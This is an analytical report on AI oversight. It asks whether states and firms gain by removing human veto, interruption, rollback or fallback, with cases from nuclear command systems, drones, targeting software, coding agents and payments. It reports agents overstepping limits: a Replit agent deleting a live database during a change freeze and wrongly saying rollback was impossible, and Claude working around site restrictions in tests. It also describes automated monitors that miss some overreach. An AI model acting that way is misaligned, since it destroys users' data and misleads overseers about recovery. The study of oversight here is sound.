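The evidence that commitment wins is strongest when an established firm faces a newcomer that hasn't yet invested and already has other problems. The newcomer can withdraw without losing much money, and the established firm may be able to use its extra capacity even if it fails to deter the newcomer. Commitment can also help a leader whose own side might desert, as it helped Cortés, but this benefit doesn't depend on the enemy changing its plans.

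The evidence that irreversible commitment deters rivals is much weaker when they are already in the contest. In the laboratory, such rivals often hit back even when it costs them money, and leaders of states mostly avoid positions they can't retreat from. An AI company that gave up its ability to undo what its AI does in order to intimidate an established competitor would be relying on this weaker evidence. It would have better precedents for discouraging a start-up that was still looking for investors, provided that the start-up could tell the ability was gone.

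## Do states gain by removing the human veto from weapons?

A state could have two reasons to let a weapon fire without human approval. The first is credibility, because an enemy may back down if nobody can call the weapon off. The second is performance, because a weapon that doesn't wait for a person can react sooner and can keep working after the enemy jams its radio link. The evidence on credibility comes mostly from nuclear weapons, and the evidence on performance from drones and targeting software.

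### The officer in the bunker

The Soviet "Dead Hand," the usual example of an automated nuclear threat, involved more people than popular accounts suggest, according to *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025). Those accounts describe a machine that would have launched the Soviet arsenal by itself if an American attack had killed the country's leaders. According to Podvig, Soviet missiles were physically unable to carry out a launch order in peacetime. If radars or satellites indicated an attack, the political and military leaders could hold a conference call and send a "preliminary command," which made a launch possible without ordering one. They would then normally wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil before deciding whether to retaliate.

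The preliminary command also authorized a reserve command post to act in the leaders' place. The post could order a launch only after confirming that nuclear explosions had occurred and that the leadership and the central command post were gone. Perimeter, a set of rockets, would transmit the order directly to the missile silos. Many writers use the name for the whole arrangement.

According to most accounts, the people at this post would have made the final decision. In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) call the system semi-autonomous and say it would have passed launch authority to a lower-level official in a protected bunker. Podvig says it is unknown how much freedom the official would have had, but concludes that someone in the chain of command would still have had to assess the situation.

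Blair's *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (1993) gave a more alarming account, based on interviews with people who had designed and operated the system. Once the general staff had activated it, Blair wrote, a small team had only mechanical steps to carry out, and the rest was automatic. In a 1984 exercise, a radio station near Moscow sent a launch order to a communications rocket, which relayed it to a missile in Kazakhstan, which then fired. Podvig replied to this kind of claim in *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (2006), agreeing that missiles could launch without help from their local crews but arguing that this has little to do with whether a machine made the decision.

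Former Soviet officials disagree about whether their military deployed an automatic trigger. In *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009), one general said the Soviets had explored automatic triggers, judged them too dangerous and unreliable, and stopped work on them. Several other former officials said the military did deploy one, but would have switched it on only in a crisis.

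In 1985 Oleg Belyakov, a senior Soviet Communist Party official responsible for the arms industry, complained that the leadership had neglected a proposal for a fully automatic system. Commanders would activate it in a crisis, "with a notification to the adversary," so the adversary would know that the Soviet Union had given up control over the decision. Podvig reports that the idea never won enough support and that the Soviet command system never operated this way.

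The Soviet Union kept the system it did build secret from the United States, so the system can't have made the Americans more cautious during that time. The journalist Nicholas Thompson, interviewed on American public radio by Raz (2009), gave three reasons for this. The Soviets were secretive by habit, they feared that the Americans would find a way to disable or trick the system, and they had built it largely to restrain themselves. Leaders who believe they have ten minutes to retaliate before they die may act on a false alarm. If someone else can retaliate after their deaths, they can wait to see whether the warning is real.

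On Thompson's account, the Dead Hand made it easier for living leaders to keep their veto, so it's a poor precedent for the argument that a state gains by removing the human veto.

### A threat over Estonia

No state has openly threatened others with an automatic nuclear launch system, so Schwartz and Horowitz tested the idea with surveys. In their scenario, set in 2030, Russia is still led by Vladimir Putin and has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia.

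In one version, Putin keeps control of the decision to launch. In the other, he announces that AI will launch automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detect a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. British and American intelligence agencies confirm that Putin has given the order and, in the automated version, that the system is on. Respondents estimated how likely Russia was to use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, and said whether they would support crossing it.

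Schwartz and Horowitz ran the survey three times. In September 2023, they surveyed 800 British adults, each of whom read one version. In February 2024, they surveyed about 1,060 and dropped a sentence saying that a computer rather than Putin would make the final decision, because a real system might have an override. In October 2024, they used this milder wording with 117 members of the British Parliament. Because this group was so small, each member read both versions, in random order.

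| Effect of automating the threat | 800 adults | About 1,060 adults | 117 MPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No significant change (about 39% either way) |
| Support for crossing the line | Lower | No significant change | About 9 points lower |
| Perceived risk of an accidental launch | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No significant change |

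In the first survey, 20% strongly opposed crossing the line when the threat was automated, compared with 10.9% when Putin kept control. But support for crossing it was between 42% and 47% in both versions. Schwartz and Horowitz later called the effects "meaningful but modest" in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026).

The MPs' answers don't fit the theory that automation works by making a threat more believable. They didn't find the automated threat more believable, yet they were less willing to defy it. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge, since nobody can reason with it, and preferred to avoid the worst outcome. Or the MPs may have thought an unprecedented automated threat would give them a better excuse for backing down. Reading the two versions side by side may also have encouraged the MPs to treat them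 differently, although Schwartz and Horowitz cite research defending this kind of design.

The public's fear of accidents also complicates the first survey's result. A threat gives its target a reason to comply only if complying makes the target safer. Suppose people put the chance of a nuclear strike at 40% if NATO crosses the line and 10% if it doesn't, so that complying removes 30 points of risk. Adding roughly the changes the survey found, 12 points to the first figure and 13 to the second, raises the chances to 52% and 23%. The automated system is then more frightening, but complying removes only 29 points of risk.

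Schwartz and Horowitz think fear of an accident could still push a target to back down. That makes sense if backing down ends the crisis and Russia then switches the system off, but if Russia leaves it on, the danger of an accident remains whatever NATO does.

### Proving that no override exists

Survey respondents were told that the system was real and running. A government facing such a threat would have to find that out for itself, which Schwartz and Horowitz say would be extremely hard. The surveys therefore can't show how much of the effect would remain if people doubted that the system was on. If they thought there was only a one in four chance that it was, and weighted the two possibilities accordingly, the 12.3-point effect would shrink to about 3 points.

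A state could try to remove the doubt by testing the system in public or letting the enemy inspect the code. But as the Soviets feared, evidence that a system works may also help an enemy defeat it. Schwartz and Horowitz think states are very unlikely to share the code for this reason. They expect rivals to rely on intelligence, the leader's record of telling the truth and how desperate the leader seems. They also argue that a threat can work even if the enemy doesn't fully believe it, since even a moderate chance that the system is real might make a government consider backing down. The surveys didn't vary that chance, so this is still a conjecture.

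A state with such a system also has a strong reason to keep a hidden override, as some rough arithmetic shows. Suppose Britain would yield to an ordinary threat half the time, and the leader who made the threat would otherwise back down. Treat the MPs' nine-point shift as a nine-point rise in the chance that Britain yields. A truly automatic system then raises the threatening state's chance of winning from 50% to 59%, but its missiles launch the other 41% of the time. If winning has a value of 1 and a nuclear war has a value of −*W*, automation gains the state 0.09 and loses it 0.41*W* on average. The state comes out ahead only if *W* is below about 0.22, which would mean that its leader minds a nuclear war less than a quarter as much as they want Estonia.

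Hardly any leader could think that. A leader who claims to have no override but secretly keeps one gets the extra nine points without the 41% chance of catastrophe. The other side can reason the same way and conclude that the claim is probably a bluff. Schwartz and Horowitz recognize this incentive and suggest that a leader caught bluffing will struggle to make the next threat believable.

The surveys also measure only the first reaction, so they can't show what Britain would do over the following years or whether Russia would end up better off. An earlier version of the study, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), *Out of the Loop*, contains a hint about the longer term. Compared with a vague threat that didn't mention nuclear weapons, the automated threat made the public more supportive of military spending and less supportive of nuclear disarmament. An explicit threat with a human in charge had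 about the same effect, so automation itself may add little to this backlash. But a state that wins a crisis with an automated threat could face a better-armed rival in the next one.

### Thirty command posts and a false order

On the night of September 26, 1983, Soviet satellites signaled that the United States had launched several missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty at the satellite command center, had a crew check the equipment and software, and they found nothing wrong. But the satellites' visual picture showed no launch. Petrov also thought that a surprise attack was unlikely, that a real one would involve far more than a few missiles, and that the new warning system was unreliable. He therefore reported a false alarm. Investigators later blamed software that had misread a signal in difficult lighting.

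Accounts differ on how close this came to war. Horowitz (2026) writes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that nuclear war could easily have resulted if Petrov had trusted the machine. Podvig thinks the danger is somewhat exaggerated. The alarm seems to have reached the general staff automatically, before Petrov's assessment, and officers there were used to false alarms. At most, the leadership might have sent the preliminary command and then waited for explosions, which would not have come.

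If Podvig is right, Petrov mattered less than the legend suggests, but human judgment mattered just as much. Officers at several command centers shared the decision, and Soviet procedure gave them all time to think. The automated system in the Estonia scenario launches as soon as the sensors report a NATO missile or strike aircraft, so an error like the one in 1983 could trigger a launch.

A less famous incident from the mid-1970s is better evidence of what people contribute. A technical fault sent an order to go on combat alert to about thirty command centers of the Soviet missile forces. Podvig reports that only one obeyed. The others recognized the order as a mistake and ignored it. Machines built to carry out valid-looking orders would all have obeyed. Although the order was to raise readiness, not to fire, the incident shows that trained people can often catch an error that software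 has passed along as genuine.

Modern AI might produce fewer false alarms than the Soviet satellites did. But Horowitz points out that developers would have to train it on simulated attacks, because there are hardly any real ones. Better technology can also weaken the human check without anyone removing it. Soviet officers doubted their equipment because it often failed, but people who work with a system that is nearly always right may stop questioning it and miss its rare errors, a tendency known as *automation bias*.

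### Why leaders hold on to the button

Soviet leaders had a strong reason to want guaranteed retaliation, but they still wouldn't let a machine make the decision. A Soviet general recalled that during a 1972 exercise, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev trembled when asked to push a button and wanted the defense minister to confirm that it was only an exercise. Schwartz and Horowitz expect most leaders to refuse to automate nuclear launch because it is dangerous and because people in power dislike giving up control over important decisions. This reluctance also makes a claim to have automated launch less believable.

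They think the temptation is greatest for a leader who is losing a war or fears that an enemy's first strike would kill the leadership. They add that such a claim may be more believable from an autocrat known to distrust the military. Horowitz thinks the main factor is a state's confidence that enough of its weapons would survive a first strike to retaliate. The more confident it is, the less it gains by taking dangerous risks with AI.

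States can build confidence in their ability to retaliate without automating anything. The Soviet military estimated that only about 15% of its mobile missile launchers would survive an attack, but that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. The United States kept a command post in the air around the clock and, according to Blair, also gave some military commanders the authority to retaliate if they lost contact with Washington. An officer might misuse that authority, but can still recognize a false alarm.

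### A drone that loses its pilot

The case for removing people from the loop is much stronger for small drones. In Ukraine, pilots steer many attack drones by radio, using video from an onboard camera. The pilot loses control if the enemy jams the signal, and may also lose it in the last seconds of an attack, when the drone drops behind trees or buildings. With software on the drone, the pilot can pick a target on the screen, and the drone then follows it by image and finishes the attack even if it loses contact.

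In *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Kateryna Bondar estimated that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to around 70–80%. At the midpoints of these ranges, an army needs between six and seven drones per hit without autonomous navigation and fewer than two with it. These are field estimates, not results from a controlled trial, and the hit rates could change as jammers and decoys do, which happens quickly. Even if the true gain were half as large, an army short of drones and pilots would want it.

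This gain passes the test for an operating advantage because the drone hits its target whether or not the enemy knows how it steers. The army would rather keep the steering method secret, since an enemy who knew it could prepare decoys or physical barriers instead of wasting effort on jamming. By contrast, a state that uses automation to make a threat credible wants the enemy to know everything about the system except how to defeat it.

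The drone also gives up less human control than the word "autonomous" suggests. A person still chooses the target and so keeps a veto. The pilot loses the ability to interrupt the attack, but only if the link fails. Rollback is impossible once the target is destroyed, whoever was steering. Drones that search for and choose their own targets would remove the veto too, and the figures for hitting targets chosen by a pilot don't show how well those drones would perform.

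Another way to defeat jamming is to send the pilot's commands through a long fiber-optic cable that trails behind the drone, as both armies in Ukraine do. The pilot can call off the attack until the last moment. The cable limits the drone's range and can snag or break, so each method suits different conditions. Schwartz and Horowitz favor more autonomy for drones, with safeguards, partly because it avoids these drawbacks. They also consider the risks far smaller than with nuclear weapons. Jamming therefore pressures armies to stop relying on radio links, but it doesn't always require them to remove the human operator.

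### A thousand targets in a day

Speed is the other part of the operating advantage. Erskine and Miller (2026) distinguish two ways AI could affect a state's decision to go to war in *Computer says, "war"*, and the distinction is also useful for understanding battlefield decisions. In automated self-defense, a machine detects an attack and responds by itself, while in decision support, AI offers predictions or recommendations and people make the final choice.

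In the 2026 war between Iran and an alliance of the United States and Israel, American forces used Palantir's targeting system, Maven, for decision support. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), it helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Maven reportedly used Anthropic's Claude model. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in June that a human makes the final decision.

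One American strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, and AI's role in it is disputed. Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, and Amodei said he didn't know what role Claude had, if any. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November.

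The war is evidence that AI can help an army strike many targets quickly, but not that removing the veto made this possible, because by Amodei's account the veto was still there. The time available for each decision depends partly on how many people an army assigns to the job. A single officer approving a thousand strikes in a day would have had 86 seconds for each, while ten officers working in parallel would have had more than 14 minutes per strike. Planners can also check many targets before a war begins.

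If an army assigns too few people to review the software's recommendations, they may approve them all. The army then formally keeps its veto but loses most of the protection the veto gave. The Pentagon's findings might show whether that happened at Minab.

Adding people doesn't help when a single decision has to be made within seconds. A crew that waits for approval to shoot down an incoming missile may lose its ship. But responding that fast is dangerous when both sides' machines are reacting to each other. Erskine and Miller warn that encounters between autonomous aircraft or underwater vehicles could escalate in ways nobody intended. Schwartz and Horowitz compare this to the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading helped wipe out hundreds of billions of dollars of market value within minutes. The market recovered, but a government can't undo an exchange of fire.

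### Pledges, a UN text and a new command

States have treated nuclear and conventional weapons differently. Britain, France and the United States stated in 2022 that humans would keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. China in effect joined them in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi agreed on the same principle. Schwartz and Horowitz note that Russia has made no such pledge.

The pledges are informal, and a state has trouble proving that it keeps a human in charge, for much the same reason that it would have trouble proving it had no override. Schwartz and Horowitz propose a binding treaty, which signatories would also write into their own laws. They concede that verifying compliance might be impossible, but argue that a formal promise would give states more to lose by cheating. Unlike a ban on autonomous drones, such a treaty wouldn't require states to give up a proven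 advantage on the battlefield.

Talks on other weapons have moved more slowly. In November 2026, governments met in Geneva to review the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots reports in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* that 98 countries supported binding rules by the middle of the conference. The governments did not agree on treaty negotiations, and JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this to opposition from the United States and Russia.

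Løvold (2026) explains in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report. Governments agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument," without settling what it will contain or whether it will be binding. Experts have two years to draft the text, and because decisions require consensus, a single government can block the result.

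Meanwhile, the Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its drone programs together. DefenseScoop reported in December 2026 that an internal memo set a target of having the command operating by October 1, 2027, more than a year before the UN experts' deadline.

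## Does the ability to undo slow down a firm that uses AI agents?

Because the enemy jams pilots' signals, a drone that can finish its attack alone beats one that needs a pilot. Firms seldom face anything like jamming, so removing the ability to undo makes a firm faster or cheaper only if that ability was taking up time or money. The four parts of undo capacity differ a lot in how much time and money they take.

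| | Cost on an ordinary day | Cost when the AI makes a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Veto | A pause and someone's attention for every action | Little if the reviewer spots the mistake, otherwise the full damage |
| Interruption | Monitoring, by a person or by software | The work lost by stopping, plus any harm done before the stop |
| Rollback | Storage, and engineers' time to set it up | Time to restore the earlier state, and any good work done since |
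| Fallback | Wages and practice for people the firm doesn't need today | Slower, more expensive work until the AI is back |

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions a day and a person needs 10 seconds to approve each one. Approval takes 2 hours and 47 minutes a day, and the agent sits idle whenever the person is away. Now suppose the firm lets the agent act without approval, one action in 10,000 goes wrong, and each mistake takes two hours to reverse. The firm then spends an average of 12 minutes a day on repairs. Even if the reviewer caught every mistake, checking every action first would save time only if more than one in 720 went wrong.

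The result is different for mistakes that nobody can repair. If each one lost the firm 500 hours of work, approval would be worthwhile even if only one action in 180,000 went wrong.

Real agents take many actions for each decision a person makes. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with the coding agent Claude Code. Each instruction led to about ten actions on average, and sometimes to more than 100. A typical session had four instructions, so a user who approved every action would give about 40 approvals.

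Rollback takes extra engineering work and can fail, but neither problem makes the agent wait for a person. AI Engineer describes a design that saves a record of each step an agent finishes. If the agent charges a customer and then fails to send the receipt, the system restarts, finds the record of the charge and sends the receipt without charging again. Programmers have to write their software in a particular way for this to work. If the record goes missing, the agent may charge the customer twice unless the payment service recognizes the duplicate. Cloudflare, which rents out isolated workspaces for agents, lists restoring a workspace quickly and not paying for idle computers among the hard engineering problems.

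### What users of a coding agent do

People who use agents a lot tend to give up their veto over each action and rely more on interrupting the agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions used full auto-approval about 20% of the time, compared with over 40% for people who had reached 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops), compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times.

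Only a minority of these interruptions were emergency stops. The most common reason, at 32%, was to correct Claude or give it technical information it lacked, and another 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

The study doesn't prove that experience makes people less cautious. People who distrust the agent may stop using it before their 750th session. Claude Code also asked for approval of each action by default at the time, so some newcomers may not have changed the settings yet. And experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

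Anthropic also examined 998,481 tool calls made through its API, the programming interface that other companies use to build products on Claude. A tool call is a single use of a tool, such as running a command or sending a message. About 73% of the calls appeared to have a human involved in some way, and 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

The 73% is Claude's estimate of the share of actions with some human involvement, not the share that a person approved. Claude judged each call by reading its context, which often contains text from a person who isn't steering the agent, such as a message that the agent is moderating. In a sample that Anthropic's staff checked, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes found involvement where there was none. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates as an upper bound. However,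 its customers may also have people who review the results later, which Anthropic cannot see.

The 0.8% is even harder to interpret. If Claude wrongly labeled one reversible call in 200 as irreversible, those errors would account for more than half of the figure. The sample also contains many long programming jobs with repeated file edits, which are easy to reverse, so a firm whose agents deal with customers or money could have a much higher share of irreversible calls. Waghmare and Sufi put a much larger share of tools in their least reversible class, but they counted each tool once, whereas agents may edit files thousands of times for each payment they send.

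A small share of irreversible calls can also add up. If each call independently has a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, a run of 100 calls has a 55% chance of including at least one that can't be undone.

Still, if irreversible actions are anywhere near this rare, a firm could have someone approve only those, rather than every action or none. In the example of 1,000 actions a day, only eight would be irreversible. Someone could spend five minutes on each of the eight and finish in 40 minutes, about a quarter of the time it would take to review all 1,000 for ten seconds each. The firm would need a reliable way to recognize those eight actions.

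### When software does the approving

In August 2026 Anthropic stopped asking most individual and team users of Claude Code to approve each action. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a separate automated check reviews actions before they run and blocks those that look destructive or outside what the user asked for. When the check blocks an action, the agent looks for another way to do the job or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the product goes back to manual approval. In October the company announced it would extend this default to most of its Claude apps.

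Auto mode replaces the human veto over most actions with a machine's veto. Anthropic argues that the human veto had already stopped working well. Users approved 97% of permission requests, although they rejected 39% of the plans Claude showed them. In a study of 1,053 paid testers, researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

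The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so people may be more careful at work. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result. It also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and serious harm the user hadn't asked for was more common with manual approval (6.3%) than with auto mode (2.4%). But users chose the mode, so the tasks may have differed.

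The automated check makes mistakes too. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier account of the system, reports that the check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. Both accounts recommend that people review high-stakes changes themselves. The programmer Simon Willison agrees that constant requests for approval don't keep people safe. But Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, points to the 11% of dangerous commands that auto mode let through and asks for more independent confirmation.

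A veto that catches so few mistakes also saves little time compared with the time spent reviewing. In the earlier example, where a mistake takes two hours to reverse, a reviewer who caught only 13.6% of mistakes would save time only if more than one action in 98 went wrong.

Anthropic says that business customers who adopted auto mode submit about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared body of code. Some of that difference may be because more productive teams adopted auto mode first. The coding tool Cursor has made a similar change. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that at some of its large customers, about 40% of agents' actions were previously blocked. With an automated reviewer, only about 7% of chats include an interruption, though a share of chats isn't directly comparable with a share of actions.

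Both products are relying less on the human veto because it takes time and people use it badly. The gain from this change is operational rather than strategic.

### Going faster because you can go back

The best reply to the argument is that the ability to undo changes can make a firm faster. A change to a product might earn 10 if it works and lose 40 if it doesn't, with an 80% chance of working. The expected gain and the expected loss are both 8, so the change isn't worth making. If the firm can reverse a failed change quickly and lose only 5, the expected loss falls to 1 and the change is worth 7 on average. A firm with good rollback can therefore profitably try things that wouldn't be worth trying without it. It can also release a change today instead of spending another week checking it.

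Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, made a similar point in his 2015 letter to shareholders. He compared irreversible decisions to one-way doors, which a company should go through slowly and after much consultation. He wrote that most decisions are reversible, like two-way doors, and that small groups can make them quickly. Bezos thought large companies become slow by treating reversible decisions as irreversible. He added that companies that make the opposite mistake tend to fail before they become large, so few people hear about them.

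*GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposes building agents on the same principle. It argues that people find it easier to judge what an agent has done than to judge a command it is about to run. The system lets the agent act, shows the person the result and offers an undo. When an action can't be undone, the system limits the possible damage in advance, for example by restricting the agent's permissions. Claude Code's auto mode already applies part of this idea. Edits to files inside the user's project skip the automated check, because version control keeps the earlier versions and people can review the changes afterward.

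Surveys of software companies also suggest that speed and recovery go together. *Accelerate* (Forsgren, Humble and Kim, 2018) surveyed thousands of people in the industry over four years. Organizations that released changes more often also recovered faster from failures, and fewer of their changes failed. Those that required approval from a manager or committee outside the team released changes and recovered more slowly, but did not have fewer failures. Requiring approval only for high-risk changes had no clear relationship with performance.

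These results are strong evidence against the idea that careful approval makes software reliable. They are weaker evidence that rollback makes a firm faster, because a well-run company may be good at both, and respondents were describing their own workplaces. They also concern code that humans wrote. Google's DORA research program, which continues the surveys, reported in 2025 that greater use of AI was associated with faster releases but less stable software. If AI produces more changes and more failures, rollback becomes more valuable, but the firm also has to use it more often.

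Rollback can replace approval only if someone notices the mistake in time and its effects haven't spread beyond what the firm controls. Payments are the obvious problem, because the money ends up in someone else's account.

### A rollback that the agent said was impossible

In July 2025 an AI agent at Replit deleted a customer's live database. Replit lets people build software by describing what they want, and the customer, an entrepreneur named Jason Lemkin, was trying it out. Fortune (2025) reports that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes and told the agent not to proceed without human approval.

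The veto Lemkin thought he had was only an instruction, which the agent could disobey. To stop an agent, a veto has to be part of the system that carries out the agent's commands.

The agent also said that rollback wouldn't work, but Lemkin reported in a post that LatestLY quotes that it did. If he had believed the agent, he might have lost data that he could have restored. People need to be able to check what they can undo without asking the system that made the mistake.

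Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones, improve rollback, and add a mode in which users can plan with the agent without letting it change anything. None of these measures requires a person to approve every action. An agent that works on a separate copy can go as fast as before, and its mistakes there don't reach customers. According to Replit's *Data recovery*, all plans now include rollback for development databases, and customers on the Core plan can restore a live database using seven days of history.

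The case supports the claim that better rollback can replace approval. But Replit made several of these improvements only after a public failure.

### Turning off the internet

Anthropic took a much blunter measure in October 2026 and cut off live web access for internal evaluations, according to Southern (2026) in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have, or worked around restrictions to reach data. The company says the cases it found had minimal real-world effects.

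Rollback would have helped little, because the sender no longer controls a form once it has gone to another organization. Anthropic could have had a person approve each website visit, but that would have made tests that run thousands of times very slow, so it stopped the whole class of actions instead. The drawback is that tests on copies of websites may miss problems that appear only on real ones.

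The company had also paused work earlier, as Mills and Sabin (2026) reported in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*. So a firm in a fierce race was willing to interrupt its own AI, even though this slowed its progress somewhat. But internal tests have no customers waiting for them, so the episode is weaker evidence of whether a firm would switch off a product it sells.

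More precise tools can make interruptions less disruptive. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes software that watches for attempts to break out of a test environment. The software blocks the action, ends that task and alerts a person, while other tests can continue.

### Acne treatment without a doctor's visit

Utah is testing a gradual move from approval to later review. In October 2026 the company Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which AI prescribes creams and other topical treatments for acne. Sunil (2026), in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*, reports that the pilot covers only mild to moderate cases and refers the rest to a doctor. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes the stages.

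| Stage | Who checks the prescription | When |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients, at least four weeks | Two physicians, independently | Before the patient gets it |
| Up to 500 patients, at least eight weeks | One physician, every case | Afterward, at least weekly |
| After that | A physician, for 10% of cases and every escalation or side effect | Afterward, with a monthly sample |

To move to the next stage, the AI must agree with physicians 95% of the time and cause no serious adverse events, and the state must approve in writing.

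The veto adds little to the patient's wait. Nolla Health says that Americans wait an average of 36 days for a dermatologist, while its app takes 10 to 15 minutes. If two physicians needed another day to approve the prescription, the patient would still save about five weeks. The pressure to drop the veto comes mainly from the cost of the doctors' time, because the service starts at $4.99 a month. If each physician spent three minutes on a case and earned $150 an hour, checking one prescription would cost $15, or about three months of a customer's payments.

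Later review can't fully undo a treatment, because nobody can take back a cream that a patient has already used. It works for acne because a doctor who finds a mistake within a week can usually stop the treatment before it does lasting harm. It would be a poor substitute for prior approval if the first dose of a drug could kill.

A monthly sample protects individual patients even less. A 10% sample has a 90% chance of missing a single mistake that causes no noticeable side effect. If the AI made seven such mistakes, the physician would have about an even chance of seeing at least one. Sampling is therefore better at revealing a recurring fault than at helping the patients it has already affected.

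Meeting the safety targets also wouldn't rule out harm. If 3% of patients would have a serious reaction, there would still be about a 5% chance that none of the first 100 did, so a first stage with no serious reactions would rule out only fairly common dangers.

An earlier Utah pilot shows that a veto doesn't always disappear on schedule. Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions for 191 drugs. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that after seven months, every renewal still needed a physician's approval. Physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals the AI recommended, below the 95% that Nolla must reach, although the two pilots have different rules. The veto made the service more expensive to run, but it also helped keep the service running when the state's medical licensing board demanded that the pilot stop. Officials cited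 the physicians' approval as a safeguard in the Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026).

### Skills that nobody decided to lose

A firm can lose its human fallback without ever deciding to remove it. Suppose an insurer gives its claims work to an AI and keeps all ten of its claims handlers in other jobs. Each year 20% of them leave, and the firm saves money by not hiring replacements it doesn't need. After five years about a third are left. If those who stay also become 10% slower at the old work each year, the group can do only about a fifth of what it once did. If the insurer has tripled its business in the meantime, the group can handle about 6% of the claims.

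The World Economic Forum commentary *The oversight paradox* argues that the other parts of undoing what an AI did depend on the same skills. People learn to recognize a bad contract by drafting contracts, so a lawyer who only reviews an AI's drafts may eventually stop noticing what is missing. A better AI could make oversight worse because people would get less practice.

Some evidence from medicine supports this. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centers that introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths in the colon that can become cancer. In examinations done without the AI, the doctors found adenomas 28.4% of the time before it was introduced and 22.4% afterward. The study wasn't a randomized trial, so changes in patients or workload may explain part of the drop. The drop took only months, much less time than it takes experienced staff to retire.

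Some skills fade faster than others. Casner and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator. The pilots could still control the plane by hand reasonably well, but had more trouble keeping track of their position and recognizing failed instruments. A firm that tests its fallback by checking whether staff remember the routine steps could therefore miss a more serious decline in their ability to follow what is happening and notice failures.

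Skill also matters when people try to rescue an AI's work. In Anthropic's study of 400,000 sessions, when a session ran into trouble, such as failed tests or repeated errors, novices reached a confirmed success 4% of the time, compared with 15% for experts. Novices abandoned 19% of these troubled sessions, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. Claude judged both the users' expertise and the results from the same transcripts, which may exaggerate the link between them. Most of the benefit came from moving from novice to intermediate, so a firm may not need to keep its staff at expert level.

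Keeping people at that level still takes time. Doing the job without the AI one day a month would take about 5% of each person's working days. This practice is easy to cut because nothing gets worse right away. Cutting it can lock the firm into its AI supplier without any strategic advantage, because rivals can't see skills fading inside another company. The firm's own managers may not notice the loss until the AI stops working.

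## What happened in markets that chose between final and reversible transactions?

Payment systems, stock exchanges and blockchains have had to decide openly whether a completed transaction should stand, whereas fallback skills can fade without anyone deciding to give them up. These markets also compete for users, so they are good places to look for evidence of whether competition wears away reversibility.

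### Who pays for a disputed card payment

For months after a card payment, the cardholder can dispute it with the bank that issued the card. That bank can take the money back from the shop's bank, which then takes it from the shop and usually adds a fee. This is called a *chargeback*. The shop can contest it with evidence such as proof of delivery. When someone uses a stolen card number online, the shop generally bears the loss.

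Shops put up with chargebacks because cards bring in customers. Suppose a shop makes $10 on each $100 sale, and loses the $90 it paid for the goods whenever a chargeback succeeds. Ignoring fees, it profits from card sales as long as fewer than one in ten are charged back. Chargebacks also let buyers take a chance on a shop they have never heard of.

Visa processed about 258 billion payments in its 2025 financial year, roughly 10% more than the year before, so chargebacks haven't made cards uncompetitive. But people also choose cards for credit and rewards, and American law has protected cardholders against unauthorized charges since the 1970s. The growth of cards therefore doesn't show how many customers would choose them just because payments can be reversed.

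### Instant transfers that stay paid

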